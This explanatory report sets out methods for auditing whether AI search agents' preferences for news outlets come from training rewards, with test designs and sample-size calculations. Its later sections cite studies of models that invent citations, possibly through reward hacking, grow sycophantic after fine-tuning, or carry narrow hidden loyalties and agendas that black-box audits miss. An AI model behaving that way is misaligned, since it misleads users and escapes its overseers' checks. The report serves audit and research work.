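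A search index and a crawler block both act before the model sees any articles, so having the model choose from a fixed list of articles removes their effect. When an agent runs its own searches, they can also influence its later queries, because an agent that finds nothing useful will try different words. A ranking rule usually acts outside the model as well, unless it is part of the instructions that the product gives the model, such as a list of preferred publishers. Such a rule would affect the product's choices from a fixed list, but not the choices of the same model without the instructions.

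Reputation and reward are the hardest causes to separate, since both change the model itself. A preference from either cause can persist when the model chooses from a fixed list, follow an outlet's name, and lead the model to include that name in its queries. Comparing checkpoints separates the two best, because a reputation learned in pretraining should be present before post-training begins. Agreement between rival companies' models is weaker evidence of reputation. The models should learn similar reputations from the same web text, while each company designs its own rewards, but two companies could also train on the same public tasks or use similar grading models.

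Of the 12 sources that Song and colleagues compared most closely, only Amazon and eBay were favoured by one model and avoided by another. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano chose Amazon 6 percentage points and eBay 18 points less often than the average source, while its GPT-5.6 Luna chose them 16 and 23 points more often. The shops' reputations on the web are very unlikely to have reversed between the two models, so something in their training probably differs. It could be a reward, but the models may also differ in size and pretraining data.

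If a newspaper blocks crawlers during training and an agent learns to rely on a free competitor instead, the agent may keep choosing the competitor after the block ends, even from a fixed list that includes both. This skew would pass the tests for a rewarded preference, even though it began with the newspaper's block.

### Bonuses for every topic and for one topic

In the idealised case of a fixed bonus *b* and a penalty of strength β for moving away from the starting model, training multiplies an outlet's odds by $e^{b/\beta}$. Taking logarithms gives

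$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \ln\frac{q}{1-q} + \frac{b}{\beta}$$

where *q* is the outlet's share before training and *p* its share afterwards. The left side is the outlet's log-odds. If the bonus is the same on every topic, the log-odds rise by the same amount on every topic, even though the shares do not. In this invented example, *b*/β is 1.

| | Share before | Share after | Rise in share | Rise in log-odds |
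|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 5% | 12.5% | 7.5 points | 1 |
| Elections | 20% | 40.5% | 20.5 points | 1 |
| Business | 40% | 64.4% | 24.4 points | 1 |

An auditor who compared only the shares might think that the reward targeted business and elections. Converting the shares to log-odds avoids this mistake. Equal rises in log-odds would not prove that training used a bonus, though, since a rule in the product that favoured the outlet on every topic could have a similar effect. Accidental rewards will also rarely raise the log-odds equally across topics. If reading a financial newspaper helps a model answer questions about companies but not about vaccines, the model is rewarded more for using it on business questions, and the newspaper's log-odds will rise more there.

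A bonus that applies to one topic raises the outlet's citation share only on that topic. Suppose training rewards the outlet only on election questions, which supply 5% of the product's news citations. The outlet's share of election citations still roughly doubles, from 20% to 40.5%, but its share of all news citations rises by only about one percentage point, say from 10% to 11%, which a broad audit could easily miss.

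A bonus that depends on political party can leave a source's average share unchanged. Suppose a model chooses between a left-leaning and a right-leaning outlet, and picks each half the time. Training adds a bonus for the left-leaning outlet when the question is about a Republican, and an equal penalty when it is about a Democrat. If *b*/β is 1, the left-leaning outlet's share becomes 73% for questions about Republicans and 27% for questions about Democrats. The average of the two is still 50%, so an auditor would find the change only by separating the results by party.

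A skew on one topic can also have an ordinary explanation. *DR Tulu* (2025) lists the websites that a research agent's searches returned partway through reinforcement learning, for 100 questions from each of four test sets. Searches on health questions returned the Mayo Clinic and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, while those on general research questions returned the OECD and the programming site GitHub. Models also adjust their preferences to the subject. In Khan and colleagues' tests, models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for medical papers but 19% for computer vision papers, though this effect was weaker for news outlets. An auditor who finds that a model favours the *Financial Times* on business questions should therefore check whether it already did so before the rewarded stage.

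### What the published patterns fit

In Yang's data, models from the same company cite similar outlets. Rewards that differ between companies could explain this, but so could differences in indexes, contracts, crawler blocks or product instructions. A reputation that all the models share can't explain the pattern alone, because it would make citations more alike across companies.

Some of the similarity within companies arises because at least two of the four OpenAI entries are the same model, GPT-4o, with different settings for how much search material it receives. These two would tend to cite the same outlets whatever the cause of the model's source preferences. Yang says his data can't pinpoint causes, but suggests training data, retrieval and training objectives as possible ones.

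An unusually high share for one outlet is also weak evidence of a reward. Yang also tested which outlets each company's models cited more than the other two companies' models did. He lists 20 for each company, and all 60 differences are statistically significant. The lists include Reuters for OpenAI, but also the weather site AccuWeather for Perplexity and the gaming site Dexerto for Google. Google probably doesn't reward its models for citing a gaming site, so a significant difference can arise without a reward.

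In the German study, Axel Springer sites had a larger share of citations on ChatGPT's website than through the API. A licence or product rule explains this better than a reward does, because a reward changes the model, so the preference should appear through both routes if both used the same model. Hagar found a left lean with fixed articles, which indexes, blocks and licensed feeds can't explain, but reputation, reward and differences between the articles could.

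The label-swap experiments on news suggest that both pretraining and post-training shape source preferences, but they don't isolate the effect of rewards. Two of the models share a Llama base, and one of them, the DeepSeek version, learned by imitating another model's answers, which can change preferences without any reward.

The models in Miyazaki and Thompson's study of Senate races differed in their first queries. Rewards for certain kinds of search could explain this difference, as could each company's instructions on election questions, but a search index can't.

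Public accusations often rest on much less evidence. Fox News' *Conservatives say AI chatbots are being weaponized with left-wing media bias* reports complaints from the Media Research Center, a right-leaning group, that chatbots rely on left-wing outlets. In one example, Gemini cited a CNN video in an answer about Graham Platner, a Democratic Senate candidate in Maine, but left out a Fox report on his old Reddit posts. This could have happened because the index ranked the Fox report low, the model had learned to rely more on CNN, or a reward favoured CNN, and a single answer isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

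A limited search (one query to a research paper database and one to news coverage) found no documented case of a deployed product that learned to prefer certain news sources from rewards in training. This is only weak evidence that no product has such a preference, because the records that would document one are inside AI companies.

### An audit in four steps

An audit can start with tests that outsiders can run, then move to those that need access to the model's training. The auditor should settle the questions first. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, fixed 900 questions and published a digital fingerprint of the file, along with his hypotheses, before he queried any model. This prevents an auditor from dropping questions that produce unwelcome results, a particular risk with a subject as political as news.

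In a **frozen-results test**, the auditor puts the questions to the live product, saves the articles its searches return, then gives those same articles to each model in rotated order. If the skew disappears, the cause is probably the search, access to pages or the product's rules, and the auditor can then check old robots.txt files and contract dates. Outsiders can do all of this for any model that accepts documents through an API, as Hagar did.

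A frozen list can't reveal a reward that changed only the model's queries, so the auditor has to test those separately. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) describes a suitable method. The researchers divided a trained agent's searches into steps, gave the untrained model the same search history at each step and asked it for the next query. Three of the four training methods lowered recall, meaning that the queries found less of the relevant material. For news, an auditor could count how often each model's next query contains an outlet's name. Because both models start from the same history, different earlier results can't explain a gap between their counts. Outsiders can compare two companies' models this way, but comparing one model before and after training requires its checkpoints.

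**Masked and swapped names.** The auditor hides the outlets' names in the frozen articles, then swaps the names between outlets. Web addresses need the same treatment because they accounted for most of the effect in Song and colleagues' tests. If the skew moves with the names when they are swapped, reputation and reward are the main candidate explanations. Outsiders can run these tests too.

New outlets could help separate those two causes, because a model can't have learned a site's reputation in pretraining if the site didn't exist yet. If the model strongly favours one new local site over others with equally plausible names, something after pretraining must be responsible, such as post-training or the product's instructions.

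The auditor repeats the tests on checkpoints, which are copies of the model from before and after each stage of post-training. Companies have the checkpoints of their own models, but outsiders can get them only for open models whose developers release them.

A change between checkpoints doesn't prove that a reward caused it. Naboulsi compared 12 checkpoints of open models to test whether rewards lead models to invent references. The rate of invented citations rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it. A simple scoring model, given only surface features of the citations and not whether the works existed, rated the post-trained answers higher 86% of the time because they cited more. Naboulsi still calls reward hacking only a possible cause. Post-training also teaches models to follow instructions, and a model that follows instructions will supply references when asked.

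The stage at which a change appears can narrow down the cause. Post-training often begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers and receives no reward. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) reports that a model became more likely to abandon an answer it knew and follow a misleading cue in the prompt. The rate rose from 5.3% in the pretrained model to 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning. If a preference for an outlet also appeared at that stage, rewards in a later stage could not have created it. The auditor therefore needs a checkpoint from just before reinforcement learning, as well as the pretrained model.

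Rewards can also change citation shares without creating a preference for any outlet. Zhang and colleagues found that an agent rewarded only for correct answers cited fewer pages than it did before reinforcement learning. Citing fewer pages per answer can by itself raise the share of the highest-ranked outlets. Requiring exactly one citation from each frozen list, both before and after training, removes this problem.

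Researchers can test whether a preference comes from pretraining or fine-tuning by swapping the fine-tuning data between models. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned two pretrained models, each on its own instruction data and on the other's. They repeated the training with three random seeds because chance differences between runs also affected the results. Across 32 cognitive biases, such as being swayed by how a choice is worded, models with the same pretraining resembled each other more than models with the same fine-tuning data. Preferences for outlets may behave differently, as the two Llama-based models suggest, but the same design would work for them.

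The most convincing experiment would change only the reward. A developer could train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with the suspected bonus and one without, and compare their choices. Song and colleagues did something similar on a small scale by changing only which invented shop's name appeared with the better product.

**Tasks and graders.** Finally, the auditor looks for the source of the reward by counting how often each outlet supplies the answers to training questions, reading the grader's instructions and checking which pages the model could open during training. The auditor can also run a label swap on the grader, giving it two copies of a report that differ only in the names of the cited outlets. If the grader scores the copy with the more famous names higher, it is adding a bonus for fame that may be unintended.

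Outsiders can do some of this for open models. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a language model whose developers released about 100,000 prompts from its reinforcement learning. The prompts cover mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, and the rewards come from automatic checks and from a language model that judges the answers. For a closed product, outsiders depend on the company to share such material.

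### How many citations the audit needs

Suppose an outlet receives 10% of a model's news citations before reinforcement learning and 12% afterwards. The number of independent citations needed from each checkpoint to detect this difference is

$$n = \frac{(z_1 + z_2)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two shares. The value of $z_1$ is 1.96 if the auditor accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. The value of $z_2$ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting a difference that exists. This gives

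$$n = \frac{2.8^2 \times (0.09 + 0.1056)}{0.02^2} \approx 3{,}834$$

so the audit needs about 7,700 news citations altogether, slightly more than OpenAI's models made in Yang's whole dataset.

The same formula shows why an auditor should test suspicious topics separately. In the earlier example of a bonus for election questions, the outlet's overall share rose from 10% to 11%. Detecting that increase takes about 14,700 citations from each checkpoint. On election questions alone, where the share rose from 20% to 40.5%, about 75 from each are enough.

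These numbers assume that each citation is independent, but links in the same answer come from the same searches and may rise and fall together. If each answer has *m* news citations with a correlation of ρ between them, the auditor has to multiply the sample by

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With five citations per answer and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.8, so the audit needs about 6,900 citations from each checkpoint instead of 3,834. Asking the same question again adds even less information, because the model will often find the same pages. For example, the thousands of answers in the Senate-race study cover only 35 races. Giving both checkpoints the same questions and the same frozen lists makes the audit more efficient, because differences between questions largely cancel out.

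### What outsiders can miss

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that auditors who see only a model's outputs can miss a hidden loyalty that appears under narrow conditions, and that checking the training data worked better.

More data won't help an audit detect a source preference if the audit doesn't cover the conditions in which the preference appears. It might appear only for one candidate, in one language or for users with certain views. Outsiders rarely know which conditions to test, so they have to test many, and each additional test adds another chance of a false alarm.

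In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) describe the same difficulty in detecting hidden agendas, including political ones, in models' answers. They built a test set with deliberately obvious agendas and tried to find them with automatic classifiers and language models acting as judges. Methods that did well in controlled tests failed in more realistic ones, where the judges weren't told what kind of agenda to expect and few answers contained one. The detectors either raised too many false alarms for auditors to handle or missed rare cases.

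An auditor who tests whether an AI agent favors any of 50 news outlets on each of 20 topics makes 1,000 comparisons. If training rewarded a preference for only one outlet on one topic, the usual 5% significance threshold will also flag about 50 other combinations by chance. Repeating the flagged tests with new questions would reduce the false alarms to two or three. But if each test has an 80% chance of detecting the real preference, the chance of detecting it in both rounds is only 64%.
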